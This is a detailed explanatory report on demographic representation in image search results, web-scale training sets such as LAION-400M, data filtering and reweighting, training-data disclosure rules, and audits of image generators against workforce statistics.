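Gilens considered whether the magazines pictured so many Black people because of where their photographers worked. In the ten largest metropolitan areas, 32% of poor people were Black, so working in big cities would explain almost none of the overrepresentation. In the poorest neighborhoods of those cities the figure was 61%, close to the share in the magazines, but only about 9% of poor Americans lived in such neighborhoods. Photographers also took between 400 and 4,000 pictures for a single story, so editors had plenty of choice. When Gilens asked the magazines' photo editors what share of the poor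 was Black, their average answer was 42%, which was too high but still 20 points below the share they printed. He suspected that unconscious stereotypes influenced their choices, but acknowledged that this part of his explanation was speculative.

Even within these three magazines, the share varied widely over time. It averaged 54% from 1965 to 1994, but in the six months before December 1994 it was 26%, slightly below the population share. A researcher who sampled only those months would have found no over-representation.

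### Occupations in image search

Most content analyses of online pictures concern jobs, because labor statistics provide a ready baseline. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, began with 96 occupations that had an obvious search term. They downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each in July 2013 and had three online workers label every picture. They dropped occupations whose search results could not show the gender mix of the workers. A search for "dishwasher" returned machines, "baker" returned people named Baker, and "hairdresser" returned hairdressers with their clients. Many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes, which some labelers still marked as male. The 45 occupations that remained had a similar gender mix to the full list in the labor statistics.

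Kay and colleagues looked for two patterns that are easy to confuse. Stereotype exaggeration moves shares further from 50%, so jobs with 20% and 80% women might be shown with 10% and 90% women in images. Uniform under-representation lowers women's share in every job, so the same jobs might be shown with 15% and 75%. An average over both jobs would show only the second pattern.

The evidence for exaggeration was weak. An S-shaped curve, which pulls the extremes further out, fitted the data better than the alternative, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence for under-representation was stronger. For a job with 50% women, the model predicts about 0.77 women for every man in the results, or 43.5% women, though the paper describes it as about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 48%. The two patterns add up in jobs dominated by men and roughly cancel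 in jobs dominated by women, where the share of women in the results is close to their share of the workforce.

In the second of their four studies, Kay and colleagues examined how the pictures portrayed people. Online workers rated the top eight men and top eight women for each job on adjectives such as "professional", "competent" and "inappropriate". They rated people of the job's majority gender as more professional and competent. The researchers had noticed many sexualized pictures of female construction workers who almost certainly did not work in construction. But they could not tell how much of the difference in ratings came from the pictures and how much from the raters' own expectations.

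Women were also under-represented on average in later counts. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) covers 105 jobs and more than 10,000 images from the summer of 2018. Women were 40% of the people in the results and 46% of the workers, and they were under-represented in 57% of the jobs and over-represented in 42%. In *An Image of Society* (2021), Metaxa and colleagues estimated that a field with 50% women would have 42% in its search results, and that one with 22% people of color would have 16%. They concluded that little had improved for women since the study by Kay and colleagues. The figures for chief executives, a common example in this literature, barely changed. Women were 11% of the search results and 27% of American chief executives in Langston's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), and 10% and 28% in Pew's study.

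The largest of these comparisons uses a different scale. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, matched Google images from August 2020 to labor statistics for 685 occupations. They scored each occupation from −1 for all women to 1 for all men, and the averages were 0.15 for the images and 0.08 for the workforce, which is equivalent to 42.5% women in the images and 46% in the workforce. They also report that the same occupations were neutral in news text, with an average of 0. The news score measures how closely the name of an occupation is associated with words such as "he" and "she", rescaled so that the most extreme categories score −1 and 1, so it can't be converted to a share of women in the same way.

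Unlike Kay and colleagues, Pew did not find that image search results exaggerate gender segregation in jobs. In 38% of the jobs Pew studied, at least 80% of workers were of one gender, but the search results were that lopsided for only 21% of the jobs. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the results and 2% of real plumbers. However, Pew used software to label gender, and the software was right for only 88% of a sample of search images checked by human coders. If it mislabeled just 7% of male plumbers as women, it would report Pew's 9% even if the pictures matched the workforce exactly. At the full 12% error rate, a job whose pictures showed 85% men would be measured at about 77%, below Pew's 80% threshold. These errors cannot explain the overall shortage of women in the results, because they would raise an average of 40% women toward 50%. Pew therefore has much stronger evidence that women are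 under-represented in search results than that the results are less segregated than the workforce.

The choice of jobs also limits these findings. For 56% of the 239 jobs on Pew's initial list, most of the pictures did not show the worker. Searches for "physical therapist", for example, mainly returned patients. *Perceptions in Pixels* notes that audits of image search mostly use queries picked by hand, such as occupations. The audits' averages describe those queries, which may differ from what people usually search for.

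Pew also searched in the languages of 18 countries. Women were 19% of the professors in Hindi results for India and 22% in German results for Germany. Pew did not have matching workforce figures for all of these countries, so it did not say whether women were over- or under-represented.

Results for one medium do not carry over to another, even in the same year. Men appeared twice as often as women in the news photos that 17 American outlets posted on Facebook from April to June 2018, according to infoDOCKET's *Men Appear Twice as Often as Women in News Photos on Facebook*, a summary of another Pew count. In Pew's search results, men appeared one and a half times as often. It is also less obvious which population to compare news photos with. About half of adults are women, but news outlets photograph legislators, athletes and criminal defendants far more often than they photograph most other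 people.

### What exists, what ranks first and what people choose

Counts of search results cannot separate the effect of how many pictures exist from the effect of the search engine's ranking. Kay and colleagues say they do not know whether web pages contained too few pictures of women or Google's program ranked them lower. Pew reports that the first woman appeared in position 3.7 on average, and the first man in position 2.0. Each group's share of the pictures explains part of that difference. In random order, a group that made up 20% of the pictures would first appear in about fifth place on average, and a group that made up 80% in first or second. Comparing the average position of all the women with that of all the men would be a better test of ranking, since the two averages would be about the same in random order.

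Stock photo libraries have the same problem, further complicated by search rankings and customers' choices. Suppose a library holds 10,000 pictures of office workers, and 400 of them, or 4%, include someone with a visible disability. The first 100 search results might include one such picture, or 1%. Of 50,000 downloads of office-worker pictures, only 250, or 0.5%, might be of pictures from the 400. All three figures are depicted shares. The 4% describes what photographers supplied and the library accepted, the 1% describes what a customer sees first, and the 0.5% comes closest to what readers will see in brochures and on websites. A training set taken from the web may include both the library's preview pages and the pages where customers published their copies, so its share may not match any of the three.

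A researcher would have to sample from the whole catalog to measure the 4%. A search for "disabled office worker" would show how the library portrays disabled people, but not how often they appear among office workers. The population share should also leave out people whose disabilities don't show in a photograph. Age is easier to compare because labor statistics record it, though coders can only estimate it from faces in the photographs.

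Two image libraries with identical holdings could also put very different pictures in front of readers, because different people use them. A 2023 study by Chichester and colleagues, described by eCampusOntario, covered five of the largest libraries, including Getty Images, Adobe Stock, Canva and Microsoft Office's. Getty licenses pictures to publishers and advertisers, while Microsoft's library is built into the software that people use to make slides.

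The third study by Kay and colleagues shows how people's choices can skew a balanced set of images. The researchers rearranged real search results into sets of eight pictures with different gender mixes, from all men to all women, and asked people to choose one picture of each occupation for a business presentation. People were more likely to choose a picture that matched the job's majority gender, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or attractive the person looked. By their main estimate, in a job where 90% of the workers are men, the odds of choosing a given picture are roughly twice as high if it shows a man. Participants did not prefer men or women in general. They also rated a set of results as better when its gender mix followed the stereotype, so a search engine that learns from what users like could come to favor stereotyped results.

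### Age and gender together

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analyzed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every collection. For the largest collection, they took up to 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbor", along with results for searches such as "female doctor". Three coders sorted each face into one of seven age bands.

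To rule out the possibility that coders judge women to be younger than they are, the researchers used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google images. Labeling error cannot explain these gaps, but they could reflect the ages at which film studios hire women and men, in which case the pictures would accurately depict an unequal industry.

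A comparison with workers in general is therefore more informative, but the available statistics are coarse. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to occupations in official US data, but the data did not give ages by gender for individual occupations, so they compared five broad industries instead. In sales, services and production, female workers were older than male workers in every year from 2019 to 2023, but in the Google images the men were older. In management, men were older than women by a wider margin in the images than in the official data for any of those years.

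The reversals are hard to dismiss, but industries are a rough unit of comparison. The researchers averaged over occupations, apparently weighting each equally, while official averages count every worker. If women in sales mostly work in a few large occupations with older staff, the two averages could differ even if the pictures of each occupation were accurate. The comparison can support a claim about industries, but not the claim that Google shows female doctors or bankers as younger than they are.

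The researchers also tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini in June 2024. They had it write 34,560 resumes, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The 16 female and 16 male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. When the researchers gave no name and asked the model to state a gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

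ChatGPT then scored the resumes from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, a difference of 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results amplification, but their baseline is a workforce in which women are not systematically younger, not ChatGPT's training data.

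### Whether the pictures change beliefs

The studies of news rely on cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television come to believe that the world resembles what they see on it. Gilens offers indirect evidence from a 1991 survey, in which the median American thought that half of the country's poor people were Black. The average answer was 50% in Michigan and Pennsylvania, where 31% of poor people were Black, and 47% in six western and plains states, where only 1% were. If people generalized from the poor people around them, these averages should have been far apart, so a national source such as the news is a plausible explanation.

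The evidence from changes over time is less convincing. The median answer rose from 39% in 1985 to 50% in 1991, while the Black share of poor people in the magazines rose from 50% to 63%. Between 1982 and 1994, the proportion of Americans who said that most poor people were Black fell from 63% to 55%, while the magazines' share fell from 34% to 26%. Beliefs and pictures moved in the same direction both times, but two pairs of surveys are weak evidence. The levels also fit poorly, since most Americans still thought the poor were mainly Black in late 1994, after months in which the magazines had shown slightly too few Black people. Beliefs may depend on many years of pictures, or they may have other sources. Gilens says that the pattern is not proof.

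Experiments can test cause and effect directly. In the fourth study by Kay and colleagues, people estimated the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later they saw search results with an altered gender mix and immediately estimated again. Their first estimates were quite accurate, and those estimates largely determined the second ones. In percentage points, the fitted equation is

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the results

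According to the paper's summary, the results shifted estimates by about 7% on average. This 7% is the weight of the share of women in the results when predicting a person's second estimate. For someone who first said 30%, results with 50% women instead of 30% would raise the second estimate by 1.4 points, from 33.6% to 35.0%. Readers can easily mistake the 7% for a shift of seven points, which would require the results to change from all men to all women.

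Pictures may have more influence when people know little about a job. In three small studies, with 130, 137 and 128 participants, the psychologists Vlasceanu and Amodio showed people mock Google results for unfamiliar professions. The Institute for Public Relations reports that people who saw a more even gender mix were more likely to think of the profession as female-dominated and chose to hire more women. Because participants had almost nothing else to base their answers on, the result is a poor guide to how pictures affect beliefs about familiar jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

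In their 2024 experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 participants search Google for pictures of occupations, for news text about them, or for unrelated things such as apples. The participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. Stanford University (2024) reports that those who had searched for pictures showed stronger gender associations than those who had searched for text, and that some of the bias was still measurable three days later. The main outcome was how strong an association was in either direction, not how accurate it was. If nine in ten workers in an occupation are women, a stronger association with women might be more accurate.

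Guilbeault and colleagues adapted the design for their 2025 study of age, which 459 people completed. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in the job. The control group searched for unrelated pictures before estimating the ages. People who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man.

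That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations or for unrelated things, but chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women is likely to pick a young woman and then give a low age. Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and people who uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years higher, a difference of about 2.4 years. But the control group also gave lower ages, by 2.15 years, for jobs they thought of as female. In the comparison that accounts for this, searching for pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years. Even this is not a clean estimate of the effect of seeing a woman instead of a man, because it compares the gender people chose to upload in one group with the gender they named in the other.

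The evidence on hiring is weaker still. People gave a higher ideal age for new employees in jobs they associated with men. But those ideal ages came from the control group, who had not searched for pictures of the jobs, so the correlation reflects existing preferences and cannot show that pictures changed them.

Images may also affect viewers in ways other than changing their beliefs about numbers. Metaxa and colleagues showed people image search results with different proportions of women and people of color, then asked whether they would feel they belonged in the field. The answers depended on both proportions and on the participant's own race and gender. An image might therefore discourage someone from entering a profession without changing their estimate of who works in it.

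The three-day follow-up is much shorter than the years of exposure that cultivation theory describes. A small effect could build up if people keep seeing the same kinds of pictures, or fade as they meet real engineers and see other images. To find out, researchers would have to vary what people see over months and measure their beliefs long after the last picture.

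## Counting groups in training sets

Content analysts can code a few hundred pictures by hand, but a training set is far too large for that. A coder who spent ten seconds on each of LAION-400M's 400 million pictures would need more than 500 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore train software to label pictures as human coders would, and check a small sample of its labels by hand. Girrbach and colleagues labeled every picture in LAION-400M that they could still download. Most earlier counts covered only part of a collection, such as the occupation pictures that Seshadri and colleagues examined.

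### Labeling 200 million people

They first ran an object detector, YOLO11, which draws a box around each person it finds, and kept every box with a confidence of at least 25%. This threshold is low, but later steps can discard false detections, whereas a missed person is lost for good. This produced about 277 million boxes, or 267 million according to the paper's appendix. One human annotator checked 200 images and found 82.5% of them correct. In 10% the detector had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. On two datasets labeled by people, the detector found men and women about equally well, and the small differences between ethnic groups or skin tones followed no consistent pattern.

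The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, in pictures 256 pixels square. They had tested progressively smaller versions of the same photographs and found that below this size, software's gender labels no longer reliably matched those given by people. The remaining data contained 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures, about 29% of the pictures they had recovered. The rule removed at least a quarter of the detected people, presumably many of them in crowds and backgrounds.

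To label gender, the researchers sampled three million boxes and asked three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to label each one female, male, mixed or unclear. All three models agreed on 73% of the boxes. The researchers took 25,000 examples of each label, mostly from these unanimous cases, to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole collection. They had to relax the rule for "mixed" because one of the models almost never chose that label. The classifier matched the agreed label for 97.2% of the test images, but these came from the same pool of agreed cases, which left out most of the difficult ones. On the two datasets labeled by people, the classifier was right 95% and 90% of the time, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect that some of the labels in the second dataset are wrong.

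For race and ethnicity, a random sample would have contained too few people from most groups, so the researchers searched the captions for countries and terms associated with each of seven categories. They sampled a million images per category and again kept only those on which all three models agreed. The classifier trained on these images matched 87.4% of the test labels. Because each image's caption mentioned a country or term associated with its category, the classifier may rely on clothing and surroundings as well as faces.

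Two people then checked a sample, and on race and ethnicity the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 versus 0.65). Both figures probably overstate agreement on typical images, because Girrbach and colleagues used the classifier's labels to choose a balanced sample. They give this as the reason their annotators agreed more than those in other studies. The two annotators most often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The classifier chose "unclear" more often than they did.

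### People, pictures and unclear cases

About 42% of the people in LAION-400M were labeled male and 35% female. The gender of most of the rest was unclear. About 28% were labeled White, roughly four times as many as were labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear race or ethnicity. The second column of figures below excludes everyone without a definite label.

| Label | Share of all detected people | Share of people with a definite label |
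|---|---|---|
| Male | 42% | 55% |
| Female | 35% | 45% |
| White | 28% | More than 56% |
| Black | About 7% | About 14% or more |

Both columns come from the same counts, so one auditor can correctly report that 28% of the people in the collection are White while another correctly reports that most of them are. The second column is easier to compare with a census, but it is accurate for the whole collection only if the people with unclear labels have the same racial mix as the rest, and they may not. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only the classifier's more confident race labels, the White share rose further.

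Gilens could set useful limits on his count of poor people in magazines because coders could determine the race of most of them. The same calculation gives almost no information here. The White share would be 28% if none of the people whose race was unclear were White, and more than 78% if all of them were. For women, the limits are 35% and 58%, so they could be either a minority or a majority.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts people or pictures. Girrbach and colleagues labeled a picture male if it showed at least one man and no women, female if it showed at least one woman and no men, and mixed if it showed both. They found that 17% of the pictures were mixed, and that the gap between male and female pictures was smaller than the gap between men and women in the count of people. This suggests that groups of men are more common than groups of women. Counting people instead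 of pictures gives a photograph of eleven footballers eleven times the weight of a portrait. By the appendix's figures, pictures of one person made up 57% of the pictures with people but contained 24% of the people.

A generator learns from whole pictures paired with captions, so counting pictures is closer to what happens in training. However, this method works less well for pictures that show people from more than one group. If the caption is "engineer explains the design to her clients", the count does not identify which person is the engineer.

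People labeled a sample of Google's Conceptual Captions, an older web collection, which allows a partial comparison with LAION-400M. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) lists 1,617 women and 1,950 men in an evaluation subset, or 45% women, the same share as among people in LAION-400M with a definite gender label. The collections differ on ethnicity, with 2,231 of the 2,633 people who had an ethnicity label in the Conceptual Captions subset, or 85%, labeled White. This difference may be real, but the labelers and their rules for unclear cases also differed, so it is less informative than the agreement on gender.

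### From the whole collection to one context

These overall shares don't measure how often each group appears in pictures of engineers or criminals. To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every picture whose caption contained at least one of 63 words, such as "burglar", "suspect" and "fraud". They left out pictures with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its overall share of the collection.

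| Group | Change from its usual share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If men are 52% of the pictures in which gender is clear, an increase of 57% raises their share to about 82%, which no one could infer from the 52% alone. The share of Middle Eastern people roughly triples, but from a low base. White people could lose 22% of their share and still be the largest group. If they are about 55% of the pictures with a definite label, they would be about 43% of those with crime words, compared with roughly 20% for Black people.

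A search for crime words in captions returns pictures of victims, lawyers, actors and reporters as well as offenders, whereas Dixon and Linz had coders separate perpetrators from police officers. Some of the words also have other common meanings. "Battery" is on the list as a crime against a person, but a web search for it mostly finds electrical batteries. The results show which groups appear alongside these words, which is relevant to what a model may learn, but they do not show each group's share of the people whom the collection presents as criminals.

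The Middle Eastern figure needs particular care because the classifier may have learned to identify that category partly from setting. If so, it may label a man at a checkpoint in Baghdad as Middle Eastern more readily than a Lebanese dentist in a Boston office. The checkpoint picture is also more likely to have a crime word in its caption, so such errors would inflate the association. The human check cannot rule this out, because it did not test crime-related pictures separately. However, another of the paper's measures is consistent with the association. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 40% of those for pictures of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any group, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

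### How filters change the balance

LAION-400M had gone through several filters before anyone counted the groups in it. A filter changes a group's share if it keeps that group's pictures at a different rate from the rest, even if it has no rule about the group. Suppose a group appears in 5% of pictures, and a filter keeps 20% of those and 40% of the others. Out of every 1,000 pictures, 10 of the group's 50 remain, along with 380 of the other 950, so the group's share falls to 2.6%.

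One common filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its picture, and discards pairs with low scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines this filter in DataComp, a project for comparing ways of selecting image-text data. CLIP filtering was more likely to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ identity and to regions outside the West, and it widened existing gaps in representation. CLIP may give lower scores to subjects that were rare in the captioned pictures it was trained on.

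Filtering a training set by language or visual appeal can also change each group's share of the images. Pew's image searches for the same job returned different shares of women in different languages, so a developer who keeps only images with English captions may change the share of women.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) gives the clearest developer account of a filter's effect. It describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data. Most of those images broke no rule, because OpenAI had set the classifiers to catch nearly every violation. To test the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full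 data produced more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suggested two reasons: the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

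If the two words had been equally common at first, the filter would have reduced women's share from 50% to 47.8%. Yet this small overall change accompanied nearly all-male pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed women from business pictures at a much higher rate than elsewhere, or the model may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is right, because it published word counts for the whole collection and not for captions about chief executives.

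OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so dogs become a third of the pictures. Counting each dog picture twice in training restores the even split. For real data, the company trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. A picture with an 80% probability received a weight of 80 ÷ 20, or 4.

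With these weights, the frequency of one word fell by only 1% and that of the other rose by only 1%. The account is inconsistent about the order of the words, so it isn't clear which one rose. Either way, women's share in the example above would end within half a percentage point of 50%. OpenAI also reports that, on the biased prompts it had found earlier, the reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

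Because of reweighting, a simple count of a collection can give the wrong training share. An outsider who counted the filtered cats and dogs would find one-third dogs, although dogs had half the influence on the model. To get the right share, an auditor needs the weights as well as the pictures.

To stop the model from reproducing training images, OpenAI also looked for near-identical pictures and kept one from each set, which removed almost a quarter of the data. It did not say how this changed the mix of people in the data. Which groups lost share would depend on whose pictures websites copy most.

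For its later model DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its filters for sexual images. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers too generally for readers to work out how they affected the balance of men and women.

### Machine-written captions

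A developer can also change the training share for a context by replacing captions, without removing any pictures. Suppose a company website has a photo captioned "Maria Lopez, chief engineer". A captioning model given only the picture might write "a woman in a dark blazer against a plain background". The photo still counts toward the overall share of women, but no longer toward the share of engineers who are women. If the model uses the word "engineer" mainly for people in hard hats, the pictures that keep that word may have a different gender mix from those that lose it.

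New captions may also state gender more often. In the pilot example, half of the captions stated gender, and women's share was much lower in the other half. If machine-written captions nearly always say "man" or "woman", few pictures will match a prompt for just "a pilot", and those few may be unusual, for example because a helmet hides the face. Machine-written captions tend to read like the ones Girrbach and colleagues generated for their own labeling. The four published examples describe hair, clothes and surroundings, and two call the subject a woman, but none gives an occupation.

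Some current generators learn entirely from such captions. Bria, which trains on licensed pictures, describes two generations of its image models in *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Both learned from 479 million images with machine-generated captions. The captions for the older model, Bria 3.2, contain up to 19.2 billion tokens (pieces of text), an average of at most about 40 per picture. Those for the newer model, FIBO, contain up to 120 billion, or about 250 per picture. Even if the pictures are identical, an auditor who searched both sets of captions for "nurse" could find different numbers of pictures and a different share of women.

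### When the training set is secret

Most companies do not let outsiders count their training data, so auditors commonly count a public collection from similar sources instead. They can't infer the training shares from the generated pictures, because that would assume that the model reproduces the shares in its data, which is what the audit is meant to test. Girrbach and colleagues used LAION-400M as a substitute for the training data of early versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that its counts predicted much of the gender skew in the models' output.

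Counting groups on the web works less well as a substitute for models trained on other kinds of data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company used no web crawlers of its own for its image and video model FLUX 3. It lists public datasets, data from commercial partners, user data and synthetic images, some of them generated by earlier FLUX models. The earlier models' output share therefore contributes to the new model's training share, which a count of the web would not detect.

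Black Forest Labs published this document because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must report. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

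One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are and so avoid discrimination. Yet the template does not require providers to count groups. A provider gives the number of images by ticking one of three boxes: under a million, between a million and a billion, or over a billion. It should describe "demographic specificities" of the data only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. It must describe the content collected by its own crawlers, including geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics, but can do so in words alone.

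The template also leaves out some steps that can change a group's share. It covers the data after filtering, so readers can't compare the filtered data with the original collection. The section on removing illegal content excludes choices made to improve a model's capability, which seem to include many filters for image quality. The section on synthetic data excludes machine-written descriptions of images. Bria could therefore correctly answer "No" when asked whether it had trained on synthetic data, though it added a note about its captions.

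In the field for other characteristics of the data, Black Forest Labs described the kind of model it was building and did not mention demographics. Bria wrote that its licensing agreements ensured "diverse representation across cultures, ethnicities, ages, genders and geographical locations". It gave no figures, so nobody can check this claim or use it as a baseline. The claim also doesn't cover the text encoders, which other companies trained on data that Bria says it cannot vouch for.

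Compliance has improved during 2026. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries and one similar document, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked a required one, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. The lab also grades each summary, giving OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Midjourney's models a D and a D+, and Bria's FIBO a B+ and an A+.

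A summary can earn a high grade without containing the figures an audit needs. Blankvoort and colleagues score how clearly and completely a provider fills in the template, and FIBO earned its A+ for usefulness without providing any demographic figures. They also note that the template requires relatively little information about licensed data, which helps explain how a model trained only on such data can score well.

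The template might have let outsiders estimate some shares indirectly. Larger companies that crawl the web are supposed to list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content. A researcher could sample pictures from those sites and count the people, although the count would not reflect any later filtering. But AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled, and that most providers that used Common Crawl had not said which version.

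California's law requires even less detail. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024), developers had to post documentation by January 1, 2026 for generative systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must cover twelve items, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data contain personal or copyrighted material. Developers don't have to count groups, and they may give the number of data points as a general range. They must say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, but not how this changed the makeup of the data. Conventus Law points out that the law requires a "high-level summary" without defining "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

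Developers could disclose more about their training data without releasing any pictures. OpenAI's keyword counts took a few minutes to run on hundreds of millions of captions. Developers could publish a similar table showing how many captions containing "nurse", "engineer" or another occupation also contain "woman" or "man", before and after filtering. This would reveal little about individual sources. The table would miss people whose captions do not include their gender, so an auditor would also need labels for a random sample of the pictures.

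## Audits of released models against outside statistics

Anyone with access to a model can count what it generates, but few people outside the company can count its training data, so most audits compare outputs with official statistics about people. The auditor writes prompts that name a role but not a gender or race, discards images without a recognizable person, labels the rest, and compares the results with workforce or census data.

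### The first audits

Three studies from 2023 set the pattern for these audits. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts, according to a table of earlier audits in Mucher and colleagues. They used software to sort faces into white and non-white, and compared the results for occupations with official American statistics, so "amplifies" in the title means relative to a population, not to the training data. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues covered many more roles, using 146 prompts but only 30 images for each. They grouped similar images into clusters instead of having someone assign each face to a race. Gupta and Brown summarize the result of *Stable Bias* as pervasive male and white dominance.

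Naik and Nushi kept the first 50 images with people in them for each job and paid three online workers to label every image, accepting a label if at least two agreed. They dropped prompts such as "a truck driver", which mostly produced trucks, and prompts that produced faces hidden by equipment, such as photographers behind cameras. They compared gender shares with labor statistics for 43 of the remaining 44 occupations. Women's share of the images was within 5 percentage points of their share of the American workforce in eight occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

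Fifty images is a small sample, so even a generator that matched the workforce exactly would often miss by more than 5 points. It would be within 5 points about half the time for a job with equal numbers of men and women, and about three quarters of the time for a job with 10% women. Such a generator would still be within 5 points for more than 20 of the 43 occupations, so chance cannot explain a count of eight or seven.

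Across occupations, the correlation between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. These correlations mainly reflect whether a model puts jobs in the right order, so a generator that showed 20 percentage points too few women in every job would still have a perfect correlation.

Naik and Nushi also plotted the share of women in Google's image search results, using the 2020 count from *An Image of Society*. The labor statistics were from 2022, so the figures they compared for each job came from different years. DALL-E 2 showed almost no women among chief executives and computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion showed almost no men among nurses and housekeepers. In these examples, the generated images were more lopsided than either the workforce or the search results. But Stable Diffusion showed a higher share of women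 among pilots and police officers than the workforce has.

With the prompt "person", DALL-E 2 produced 70% men and Stable Diffusion 66% women. DALL-E 2 produced no images of Black people for 72% of occupations, and Stable Diffusion produced none for 37%. Chance could explain a few such absences, but not absences in most occupations. For example, Black people were 6.6% of computer programmers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 table, and a generator that matched this share would produce no Black programmers in about 3% of samples of 50.

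### How far chance can move a share

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* images is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Images | Margin when the share is 50% | Margin when the share is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | ±1 point |

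An audit with 100 images per job can easily detect a gap of 20 percentage points but cannot reliably detect one of 5. The auditor needs four times as many images to halve the margin of error. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, and it accounts only for random sampling error, not for labeling errors, errors in the official statistics, or the effect of which jobs the audit includes.

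### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown gave four versions of Stable Diffusion five differently worded prompts for each of 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. They generated 20 images per prompt with each version, or 100 per job and version and 8,000 in total. Women's share of the workforce averages about 50% across the 20 jobs in their figures, so an even split and the workforce give the same overall baseline but different baselines for individual jobs.

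| Version | Men in the images | Average distance from an even split | Average gap between women's share of the images and of the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

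The title *Newer Is Not Fairer* fits the results measured against an even split of men and women, since the newest version is no closer to that split than the oldest. However, the newest version is clearly the closest to the workforce. The results differ because the older versions often showed men in jobs that women mostly do. If a version cuts the share of men in such a job from 60% to 30%, it moves closer to the workforce but goes from 10 to 20 percentage points away from an even split.

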